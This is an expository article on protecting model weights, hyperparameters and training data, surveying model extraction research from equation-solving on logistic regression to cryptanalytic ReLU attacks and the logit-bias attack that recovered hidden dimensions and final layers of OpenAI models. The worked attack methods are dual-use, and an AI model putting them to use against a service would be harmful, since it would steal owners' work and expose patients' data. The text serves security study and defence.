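# Protecting secrets in machine learning systems: model weights, hyperparameters and training data

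## What machine learning systems keep secret, and why it is hard

A machine learning system, such as a spam filter, speech recogniser or chatbot, is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Organisations that build these systems usually try to keep four things confidential: the algorithm and architecture (the learning procedure and the form of the model), the weights (the numbers the model learns), the hyperparameters and other configuration (settings the builders choose), and the training data (the examples). Most also want outsiders to use the system, often for a fee. These aims conflict because the program computes every answer from the things its owner wants to hide.

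### A hospital's risk classifier

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 50,000 past patients. Each record contains twenty measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose, and notes whether the patient developed cancer, diabetes or neither over the next ten years. The hospital wants a program that reads a new patient's twenty measurements and estimates how likely each outcome is. A program that sorts inputs into categories like this is called a classifier.

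The simplest design computes one score per outcome. It multiplies each measurement by a number of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

The x's are the patient's measurements, and the w's and the b are the weights, or parameters. Each of the three outcomes has its own formula of this kind, so the model consists of 63 numbers. The scores z are the logits, which can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If a patient's logits are 2.0 for "neither", 0.5 for cancer and −1.0 for diabetes, softmax gives 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The logarithms of these probabilities (the log-probabilities) are −0.24, −1.74 and −3.24, and the gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits.

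Training finds the 63 numbers, which start out random. For each past patient, the training program computes the three probabilities, looks up the actual outcome, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The result is called the cross-entropy loss. For the patient above, it is 0.24 if she stayed healthy and 3.24 if she developed diabetes. The program then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, moves the weight a small step that way, and goes through the records repeatedly until the loss stops falling.

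The size of that step, the learning rate, is a hyperparameter. So is the regularisation strength, which sets how heavily the program penalises large weights. This penalty makes the model less likely to fit the quirks of individual patients. The program does not learn these values during training. Builders usually choose them by training many models with different settings and keeping the best one.

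A neural network puts several such stages in a row, with a simple nonlinear function between them, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the hospital inserts a middle layer of ten units between its twenty inputs and three outputs, the model has 243 weights instead of 63. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines the architecture as the number of layers, the size of each one and any constraints on the weights. The number of layers is therefore both a hyperparameter and part of the architecture. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are much bigger but end in the same step. They compute one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and then apply a softmax.

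The hospital now wants to sell its classifier to other clinics. It keeps the file of weights on its own server and opens a query interface, or API. A clinic sends twenty numbers, gets three probabilities back and pays per query. The clinic has black-box access because it sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who also sees the weights has white-box access. Black-box access comes in degrees, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The interface may return all the probabilities or only the most likely category, and it may cap the number of queries.

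### Who wants the secrets kept

The owner's main reason for secrecy is money. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov list what makes a network expensive to reproduce: collecting the data, training many models to find good hyperparameters, and paying for the final training run. The hospital spent years on its records, and anyone who obtains the 243 numbers gets the benefit of that work for free. McGraw and Farrow (2024), in *Interview with Gary McGraw*, discuss an estimate of 63 million dollars for training OpenAI's much larger language model GPT-4, nearly all of it for computer time. McGraw, a software security specialist, says he got the figure by "fishing around", because OpenAI had stopped officially discussing architecture, starting with that model. He also describes large companies restricting access to the text collections they had gathered. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall,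 Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that companies mostly prefer to hide how they collect data, train and fine-tune, though some, including Meta, have developed models under the label of open source.

The patients gain nothing from the hospital's commercial advantage, but they do care whether a stranger can learn their diagnoses. This is a practical worry when someone has white-box access to the model. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable images of specific people from a face recognition model, and the holder of a language model's weights can extract sensitive strings, such as credit card numbers, from its training text. Some motives for hiding data do not protect the people in it. Hall and colleagues count copyright holders among the groups that ask for disclosure, and it is harder for copyright holders to charge a builder who never discloses which works went into a model.

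Knowledge of a model also helps an attacker fool it. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to force a wrong answer, and an attacker who has the weights can easily compute one. A spammer who had the weights of a spam filter could adjust messages until they passed. This looks like a weaker reason for secrecy than the other two. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) argues that hiding the model gives little protection against such attacks, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker can query the hidden model, build a rough substitute from the answers, find inputs that fool the substitute, and expect many of them to fool the original.

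### Two principles about secrecy

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, McGraw's research group, put the general difficulty into a slogan. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, break a generic system into nine components, find 78 risks in them, and then go through ten principles of secure design. The eighth is "Remember That Hiding Secrets Is Hard". (A follow-up of January 2024 on large language models arrived at 81 risks, by BIML's own count.)

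McGraw and colleagues write that an engineer may want to conceal the algorithm and model, the hyperparameter and configuration values, and other details of how the system trains and performs. They call secrecy "a sound strategy" for improving security but say it should not be the only mechanism. Their reasons are specific to machine learning. Builders often start from an existing model and train a few layers of their own on top, and an attacker who knows they did so may find those layers easier to extract. Even without that knowledge, an outsider can copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Removing names from the training data does not reliably make it anonymous.

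The older principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six requirements for a military cipher in 1883. One of them, in Hall and colleagues' approximate translation, is that a cipher should not depend on being hidden, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble". Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied the idea to computers as the principle of "open design" (reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Under this principle, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, so that many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it.

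Neither principle says that hiding a design is useless. Saltzer and Schroeder write in a footnote that people used to military security would also keep the design secret, since this makes breaking in harder and especially increases the risk of detection. Hall and colleagues concede that, of two equally well-built systems, the undisclosed one may be harder to attack. They object to relying on obscurity, because it gives the owner a false sense of security and does not remove the flaws it hides.

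Kerckhoffs and the Berryville group agree on most of this, but they differ on what remains secret once the design is public. For Kerckhoffs it is a key, which is short and has no value except for opening messages. In the hospital's case, the natural candidate for a key is the file of weights, with the architecture published. Publishing the architecture might give away little, since a few architectures accounted for most deployed models when Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote in 2020. But the weights, which are supposed to keep a thief out, are also the product the thief wants.

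### Why weights make a poor key

Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors propose two tests for any secret a defender keeps. The owner must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an adversary who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. They wrote these tests for defences against adversarial examples, but the tests also apply well to other secrets. A good password nearly passes both, while the hospital's weights fail both.

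Extraction is hard to prevent because the classifier has to return useful numbers to every paying customer, and any of them could be an attacker. A login page answers only yes or no, almost always no to someone who is guessing, and it can stop answering after a few wrong guesses. Saltzer and Schroeder called it the biggest complication of shared computers that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user". McGraw and colleagues suggest withholding answers from untrusted users when the model's confidence is low, but admit that this seriously constrains normal engineering. The classifier also returns predictions for inputs that no doctor would submit. Papernot notes that nothing in the usual design checks whether an input makes sense, and softmax always spreads its probability over the known categories, so an input of nineteen zeros gets a prediction even though no patient could have those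 values.

Those replies depend on the weights in a very regular way. In the 63-number version of the classifier, a customer can send the same record twice, with blood glucose one unit higher the second time. The gap between the log-probabilities for diabetes and "neither" then changes by exactly the difference between those two classes' weights on glucose, so two queries are enough to learn that difference. A middle layer makes the algebra harder, but the replies still depend on the weights.

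A network's output depends on its hidden parameters, but a cipher's output also depends on its secret key, so dependence alone does not fully explain why parameters are hard to protect. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov attribute the difference to design goals. Cryptographers spent decades learning to build ciphers whose keys stay hidden even from an opponent who chooses the inputs and studies the outputs. Networks are optimised for accuracy, without regard to chosen queries, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say it would be "deeply surprising" if networks resisted such attacks anyway. They also note two limits to the comparison. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if it merely looks non-random, whereas an attack on a model is interesting only if it recovers actual parameters. In addition, a network that reduces a large image to a single probability reveals little per query.

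Encrypting the computation does not help with this leak. Secure inference protocols hide the customer's input from the owner and the owner's weights from the customer. But the customer still receives the correct prediction, and the protocols provide no guarantee about what that prediction reveals.

Unlike a password, which is arbitrary, a model's weights are a product of its training data, so guarding the data store is not enough to protect the patients. McGraw and colleagues write that a useful model "must by its very nature reveal something about its training data". How much it reveals depends partly on who wrote the training code. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) shows that malicious code can produce a model that scores well on the standard quality measures but leaks a significant amount of its training data, even to people with only black-box access. A hospital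 takes that risk when it runs somebody else's training software without reading it. Erasing a patient's record at her request is also difficult. The hospital can remove the row from the database, but removing her influence from the weights may require retraining the model without her, which is expensive and often infeasible for a large model.

Model weights also fail the replacement test. When a password leaks, the owner changes it and the old one stops working. The hospital could retrain its model and get different weights, because training involves chance, but the stolen weights would still predict cancer as accurately as before. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over data after its release "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they found systems that provided it rare and incomplete. Medical histories are worse still, because the hospital can't replace them at all.

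### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's access depends on their position. An API customer can send queries and see the answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that attackers can infer a model's architecture, parameters and hyperparameters from these queries and answers. (Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or reproducing its behaviour, from its outputs.) A co-tenant rents space on the same physical machine as the hospital's server and watches side channels, such as timing and memory use, which leak information outside the intended output. A network observer can see the pattern of traffic even if encryption hides its contents. Saltzer and Schroeder already described "traffic analysis" as a way to infer some of the contents from that pattern. An insider works for the owner or one of its suppliers.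 A holder of the weights has the file through theft, a leak or a lawful download.

| Position | Algorithm and architecture | Weights | Hyperparameters and configuration | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Partly, by inference from answers | Close copies of small networks; for larger models, mostly imitations of behaviour | Some, by inference | Traces |
| Co-tenant on the same hardware | Partly, from side channels | An approximate copy in some experiments | Some, from side channels | Possibly, if training runs on the shared machine |
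| Network observer | Hints at most | Not directly | Hints at most | Not directly; the exposure is of users' queries and the answers to them |
| Insider | As far as access rights go | As far as access rights go | As far as access rights go | As far as access rights go |
| Holder of the weights | Largely, from the layout of the file | All | Those that shape the file, such as layer sizes; the learning rate is not in it | Partly, by reconstruction |

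People can move between these rows. Papernot warns that a black-box model may not stay one, because an insider can leak it or a customer who owns a device containing the model can take the software apart. If the hospital ships its classifier inside a bedside monitor, any buyer could reach the bottom row.

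## Recovering exact parameters from a model's answers

An API customer can treat each answer as an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. For the simplest models, a few dozen answers are enough to work out every weight. Neural networks require far more queries and more sophisticated methods, and for commercial language models the best-known attack recovers only the last layer.

### Solving for the weights

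*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) begins with logistic regression, the two-outcome version of the hospital's classifier. The model computes one score from its d inputs, z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees p can recover z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the weights and b, and d + 1 answers determine them all as long as no equation follows from the others.

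Suppose a model has two inputs and its owner is hiding the parameters w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. An attacker needs three queries to recover them.

| Query | Answer p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + b = 1.5 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 | w₂ = −1 |

The attacker can then compute the answer to any query without using the paid service. For the input (3, 4), the score is 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the service would return 0.8176.

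On a range of public data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, an attack cost under ten cents. They also attacked Amazon's live service, using models trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Extracting a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs, not on the amount of training data. A two-outcome version of the hospital's model could be extracted with 21 queries, whether the hospital had collected 50,000 records or five million.

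With a third outcome, 21 queries are still enough. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so two of the hospital's three formulas, each taken relative to the third, contain all the information. Together they have 42 unknowns, and each answer gives two gaps. Tramèr and colleagues used a more general method, in which a program searches for weights that reproduce all the answers seen so far. It needed more queries than the algebra requires, but it also works on a network with a hidden layer. For one such network with 2,225 unknowns, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test records, and 11,125 queries raised the agreement to 99.96%.

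With a hidden layer, though, the search can end at different weights that reproduce nearly every answer. Fidelity is how closely a copy agrees with the original on all inputs, including those the original gets wrong. To define this precisely, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. They aimed for an ε close to the limits of computer arithmetic in their attack.

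### Finding neurons by their kinks

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line and plots the output, the graph consists of straight segments joined at kinks, and each kink occurs where the value entering some neuron's ReLU passes through zero. If the slopes at two places on the line differ, there is a kink between them, which the attacker can locate by repeatedly halving the interval and measuring the slopes again.

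Suppose a network's output contains the term 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4), along with contributions from many other neurons. At the point (2, 0), the value inside this ReLU is zero. The output's slope changes by 3 × 2 = 6 when the attacker crosses this point in the x₁ direction, and by 3 × 1 = 3 in the x₂ direction. No other neuron switches there, so the other neurons' slopes cancel out of the difference. The two changes give the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 to 1, and the position of the point gives the constant b, since 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + b = 0 means b = −4.

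The attacker cannot learn the overall scale of a neuron's weights but does not need to, because doubling the weights going in and halving the weight going out leaves every output unchanged. The sign matters more, and the bend alone does not determine it. The term 3 · ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂ + 4) also bends at (2, 0), and its slope in the x₁ direction also rises by 6, from −6 to 0 instead of from 0 to 6. The attacker does not know the other neurons' slopes and so cannot tell the two cases apart.

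An attacker can test a guess at the sign by finding an input that should push this neuron's value slightly below zero while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. If the guess is right, the ReLU still gives zero, so any change in the model's output shows that the guess is wrong. But the attacker can construct such inputs only when the layers are narrow enough compared with the input. In the general case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which doubles the work with each extra neuron.

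Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, they can compute its output and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can no longer freely set the values entering them, and because about half the neurons output zero for any given input, which hides the weights leading out of them. The attacker therefore has to merge partial results from many kinks of the same neuron. The attacker can identify kinks from the wrong layer because the weight ratios computed from them do not agree with one another. Rounding errors also grow with depth. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second and could ruin the third, until the researchers added a step that refines each layer before moving on.

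Their results were precise, but the networks were small.

| Network (inputs, hidden layers, output) | Parameters | Queries | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Extracting the largest network, which classified images of handwritten digits, took less than an hour. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the architecture, could send any real numbers as input, and received the full unrounded output, computed with 64-bit arithmetic.

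### Signs without guessing

A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs, far too many to try. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the guessing with measurements whose number grows only polynomially with network size. In its main technique, the neuron wiggle, the attacker starts at a kink and nudges the input in a direction that changes the target neuron's value a lot and the other neurons' values little. The ReLU passes this change on to the output only on the neuron's active side, so the attacker nudges in both directions and notes which one moves the output more. Other neurons add noise, so the attacker repeats the comparison at about 200 kinks and takes a statistical vote.

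They tried this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Finding the signs took about half an hour, assuming a 256-core computer that processes a layer's neurons in parallel. The attack also works if the interface returns softmax probabilities instead of logits.

This experiment recovered only signs. The researchers assumed the rest of each weight was already known from the 2020 method, which turned out to be a large assumption.

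### When the interface returns only a label

The owner could reveal less by returning only the predicted category, without numerical scores. Tramèr and colleagues had already tested this defence on simpler models, and their labels-only attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, though they needed up to a hundred times more queries. The defence looked stronger for ReLU networks. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that returning only labels would easily defeat their attack. An attacker who sees only "dog" or "car" cannot measure the slope of the network's output, and so cannot detect the kinks where that slope changes.

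The attacker can find the decision boundary, where the label changes, but a point on it reveals nothing directly about any individual neuron. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) based the first attack on this boundary in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their method needed exponential time and had been shown to work only on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can make far more use of the decision boundary. The boundary is flat inside any region where no neuron switches. It usually bends when it crosses into a neighbouring region, and it can bend only where a neuron's value is exactly zero. The attacker therefore finds one point on the boundary and follows the flat patch until it bends. The bend, called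 a dual point, lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's kink. Dual points are a tiny fraction of all kinks, but they are enough for the rest of the attack. The paper reports extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes the attack harder, but an attacker can still recover the weights from the shape of the boundary.

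### How deep the attacks reach

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating the Deep* that the problem was not nearly solved for ReLU networks, despite the headline figures of about a million parameters. Before their work, they write, no method could efficiently recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, whether the attacker saw full outputs or only labels. The one exception they know of is the fourth layer in the labels-only experiment, which they attribute to that layer being much narrower than the ones before it. The obstacle was recovering each neuron's weights up to sign, a step that earlier work had taken for granted. In deep layers, the equations often contained too little independent information to give a correct answer, and the attacker could mistake a kink from a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack. In an earlier benchmark, Foerster and co-authors had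 recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in a fourth layer after 36 hours.

Liu and colleagues repaired both faults and carried out the attack from start to finish. They knew the architecture but had to work out the weights and their signs from queries. The deepest networks they attacked successfully had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. For the CIFAR-10 version, they used roughly 930 million queries and about 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but this figure overstates the attack's success because almost all of the network's roughly 25,000 weights are in the first layer, where recovery is easiest. From the third layer to the eighth, the share was between 90% and 95%. The missing weights affected more than a quarter of the inputs. On the remaining 73%, the copy's relative error was at most 0.00036. When the researchers doubled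 the width to sixteen neurons, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

Some neurons are also hard to recover in principle, because they are active for practically every input and the attacker can't reach the kink where they switch off. Ito, Miura and Todo show in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a single such neuron can stop the labels-only attack, and that finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder with depth. How common these neurons are seems to vary between networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active neurons in their networks after training, while Liu and colleagues traced much of the error in their CIFAR-10 copy to one neuron that was active 98% of the time. Ito and colleagues propose recovering the missing parameters from their effects on deeper layers.

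Work on recovering exact parameters accelerated in 2026. *Normal Alignment* (2026) uses a more accurate vote to determine each neuron's sign from labels alone, so the attacker no longer needs to try combinations of signs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that labels-only attacks had spread to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but that designs that keep only the largest value in each patch of an image had remained an open problem. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) consider attackers who do not know the network's architecture.

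### Why language models are out of reach

None of these attacks carries over to the models behind commercial chatbots. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives five reasons. Language models take discrete tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. They use activation functions other than ReLU, and smooth functions lack the kinks that the attacks look for. They contain parts that the attacks cannot handle, such as attention, which lets each position in a text draw on the others. They are orders of magnitude larger than any extracted network. And their interfaces return numbers of limited precision, whereas the ReLU attacks generally rely on 64-bit outputs.

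Size alone would probably protect a large language model from these attacks. Liu and colleagues used close to a billion queries on 64 hidden neurons, and a single layer of a large language model has thousands. But the attacks all work from the input side, recovering one layer at a time, and the output side of a language model is much simpler.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model first turns the text it has received into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. It then multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the results are the logits:

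logits = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension h. In the open model LLaMA, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while h is between 4,096 and 8,192 depending on the version. Each answer is a list of 32,000 logits computed from only a few thousand numbers, so most of the logits can be predicted from the rest.

A toy model with four tokens and h = 2 shows the effect. Suppose two prompts produce the logit vectors (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other logit vector this model can produce must be a mixture of these two. If a third prompt gives logits that start with 3 and 2, the mixture has to be 3 times the first vector plus 2 times the second:

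3 × (1, 0, 1, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (3, 2, 5, 4)

The attacker can predict the last two logits, 5 and 4, without seeing them. The vectors have four entries each but all lie in one two-dimensional plane, so the attacker learns that h is 2. The plane depends on W, so it can also serve as a signature for recognising a model.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and writes the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden state, so Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. Q therefore has at most h independent columns. The attacker counts them with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The number of non-zero singular values is the number of independent columns. For the three toy vectors, the values are 7.68, 2.01 and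 0, so h = 2. In a real model, rounding makes the zeros slightly positive, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models. For five of them, the measured h was within one of the correct value. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The decomposition also recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix G. It writes Q as U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and the first h columns of U × Σ equal W × G. In the toy model, W might have the columns (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), with (3, 2) as the third prompt's hidden state, or the columns (1, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), with (3, −1) as the hidden state. Both versions give the logits (3, 2, 5, 4). The researchers prove that, for the usual kind of language model, the logits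 cannot determine W exactly. After they accounted for G, the error in the open models' recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random guess.

### Getting logits from a restricted interface

No production interface they knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number the customer could add to the logits of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely to appear. Customers use this, for example, to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers.

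Together, the two features let a customer recover every logit relative to one reference token. The customer could add a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which lifted them into the top five beside the token that was already most likely. Because log-probabilities have the same gaps as logits, the customer could then subtract the bias to find how far each token's original logit was from the top token's. In the toy prompt with logits (3, 2, 5, 4), adding a bias of 10 to the second token raises its logit to 12, so its log-probability exceeds the third token's by 12 − 5 = 7. Subtracting the bias gives −3, the true gap between 2 and 5. Each query yields four such gaps, so the customer could work through the whole vocabulary by repeating the process. The gaps are enough because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

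Tighter restrictions slowed the attack but did not stop it. Even if the interface returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or −1, lowering another token's bias makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of that change reveals the other token's probability. If the interface returns no log-probabilities, the attacker can raise a token's bias until that token overtakes the top one, and the bias required gives the gap between their logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the four-token method.

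With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension h | Cost of finding h | Cost of finding W, up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
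| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. The researchers also extracted the matrix from ada and babbage, with an error below 0.0007. They did not extract it from the other three models, in order to protect the weights.

Recovering W reveals only a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million of the model's 65 billion parameters (0.4%). The researchers see no obvious way to recover the next layer down, because the computation before W is not linear, and they say that learning W has no immediate practical consequences. The width is more informative because it often correlates with a model's total size, which OpenAI had stopped publishing. The result matters mainly because outsiders had never before recovered exact parameters of a deployed language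 model.

### What providers changed

Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren independently found the same weakness and published it the same month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues took this as evidence that keeping the weakness secret would not have stopped malicious users from finding it. They had warned the affected providers beforehand, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed the option to get log-probabilities for every token of the customer's own prompt, which would have let an attacker collect many logit vectors from one query.

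Every proposed defence has a drawback. Removing logit bias blocks the published attack but takes a useful tool away from honest customers, though letting them list forbidden tokens would preserve part of its function. A provider could also forbid customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities in one query, but that only makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding noise to the logits makes the answers less useful. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt requires a record of what all users send, since one attacker can open many accounts. A limit tuned to the model's width would also reveal the width. Systems that look for suspicious patterns of queries have often failed against attackers who knew about them.

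The provider can also alter the model. The attack works only because h is smaller than the vocabulary, so an extra layer wider than the vocabulary, followed by a nonlinear function, would defeat it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly GPT-4's, that layer would add more than ten billion weights. A smaller change is to pad the hidden state with random numbers and give them small weights in W. The researchers made a model of width 768 look 1,024 wide this way, with little effect on its predictions. This disguises the width without changing the model's real weights.

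A service's exposure depends on its current settings, which the provider can change at any time. A service is most exposed when it offers both log-probabilities and an adjustable bias, though the bias alone is enough for the slower attack. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues expect that other controls, such as temperature, which sets how random the output is, could also leak logits if customers can vary them freely. They doubt that providers can hide logits completely in the long run, partly because customers want them.

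### A private layer on a public base

The same algebra shows why a private final layer can be easier to extract when its owner trained it on top of a public base model, as McGraw and colleagues warned. The unknown matrix G appears in the attack on OpenAI's models because the attacker cannot see the hidden states. If the base is public, the attacker can run their own copy and compute the hidden state for every query. Only the private layer is then unknown, so the problem becomes the logistic regression of Tramèr and colleagues, with the h hidden numbers as the inputs. For a two-category classifier on a base with h = 4,096, extraction takes 4,097 queries if the interface returns precise probabilities.

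In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and co-authors extracted the private final layer of a model built on a public base. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe that method as quite similar to their own. Retraining the base layers as well protects the owner better, because the hidden states that the attacker computes from the public version are then slightly wrong and the attacker's equations no longer give the exact weights.

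## Inferring hyperparameters, architecture and training recipe

A model's weights contain no explicit record of how its owner trained it. A thief who extracts the hospital's 63 numbers still lacks the regularisation strength, the learning rate and the list of settings that the hospital tried and rejected. Finding good settings usually takes more computer time than the final training run. But some settings leave measurable traces in the weights or the model's answers, and researchers have recovered several of them.

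### Solving for the regularisation strength

Training with regularisation minimises loss + λ × penalty, where λ is the regularisation strength and the penalty is commonly the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the slope of this expression with respect to every weight is zero. A developer chooses λ and then searches for weights that satisfy this condition. Wang and Gong (2018) showed in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* that an attacker who has the weights, the training data and the algorithm can solve the same condition for λ.

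Ridge regression, which fits a linear formula by least squares with a squared penalty, needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose there are two training records, with inputs x = 1 and x = 2 and outcomes y = 2 and y = 3, and the model predicts y as w times x. Training minimises

(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw²

Setting the slope to zero gives −16 + 10w + 2λw = 0. The 16 is twice the sum of the products xy, which is 8, and the 10 is twice the sum of the squares x², which is 5. Solving for λ gives

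λ = 8/w − 5

If the learned weight is 4/3, then 8/w is 6 and λ is 1.

In a larger model each weight supplies an equation of its own. Let b be the list of the loss's slopes and a the list of the penalty's slopes. The condition is then b + λa = 0, which for the hospital's classifier means 60 equations (leaving out the three constants, which builders often do not penalise) and one unknown. Training stops slightly short of the minimum, so the equations disagree a little, and the attacker takes the least-squares answer:

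λ = −(a · b)/(a · a)

Wang and Gong proved that this formula gives the exact value of λ when the model's weights are at an exact minimum, and that for small deviations the error grows in proportion to the distance from that minimum. They tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on six public data sets. For the regression methods, the estimates were off by less than 0.01%. The attack also worked on small neural networks, and on models whose weights the attacker first had to extract with the equation-solving method of Tramèr and colleagues.

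The method makes strong assumptions about what the attacker knows. A rival without the hospital's 50,000 records cannot write down the equations. An attacker who does not know the algorithm is also blocked, sometimes permanently, because two algorithms with different values of λ can produce identical weights. The method also recovers only settings that appear in the training objective, which excludes the learning rate, the batch size (how many records the program processes before each adjustment) and the architecture.

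### What a customer saves

An attacker who has the training data but not the hyperparameter λ could be a customer of a cloud service that trains models. The customer uploads the data, and the service chooses λ by a secret procedure and charges for the computing time. In Wang and Gong's attack, the customer pays the service to do this on a small sample, infers λ from the result, and then has the service train on all the data with λ fixed.

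They tested the idea on Amazon Machine Learning with a set of bank records. Amazon did not reveal the weights, so they first extracted them with 200 queries.

| Method | Training cost | Loss of accuracy relative to full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tune and train on all the data | $1.02 | none (the baseline) |
| Tune and train on a 15% sample | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Tune on a 3% sample, steal λ, train on all the data | $0.16 | 0.92% |

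In simulations, the saving grew with the size of the data set. But the result is weaker evidence of theft than it appears, because SigOpt, an outside tuning service, chose λ in this test, so the test revealed none of Amazon's own secrets. The 3% sample also contained fewer than 700 records, few enough for a customer to tune the model on a laptop without stealing anything. Wang and Gong, however, assume a customer who lacks the computing power or expertise to do so.

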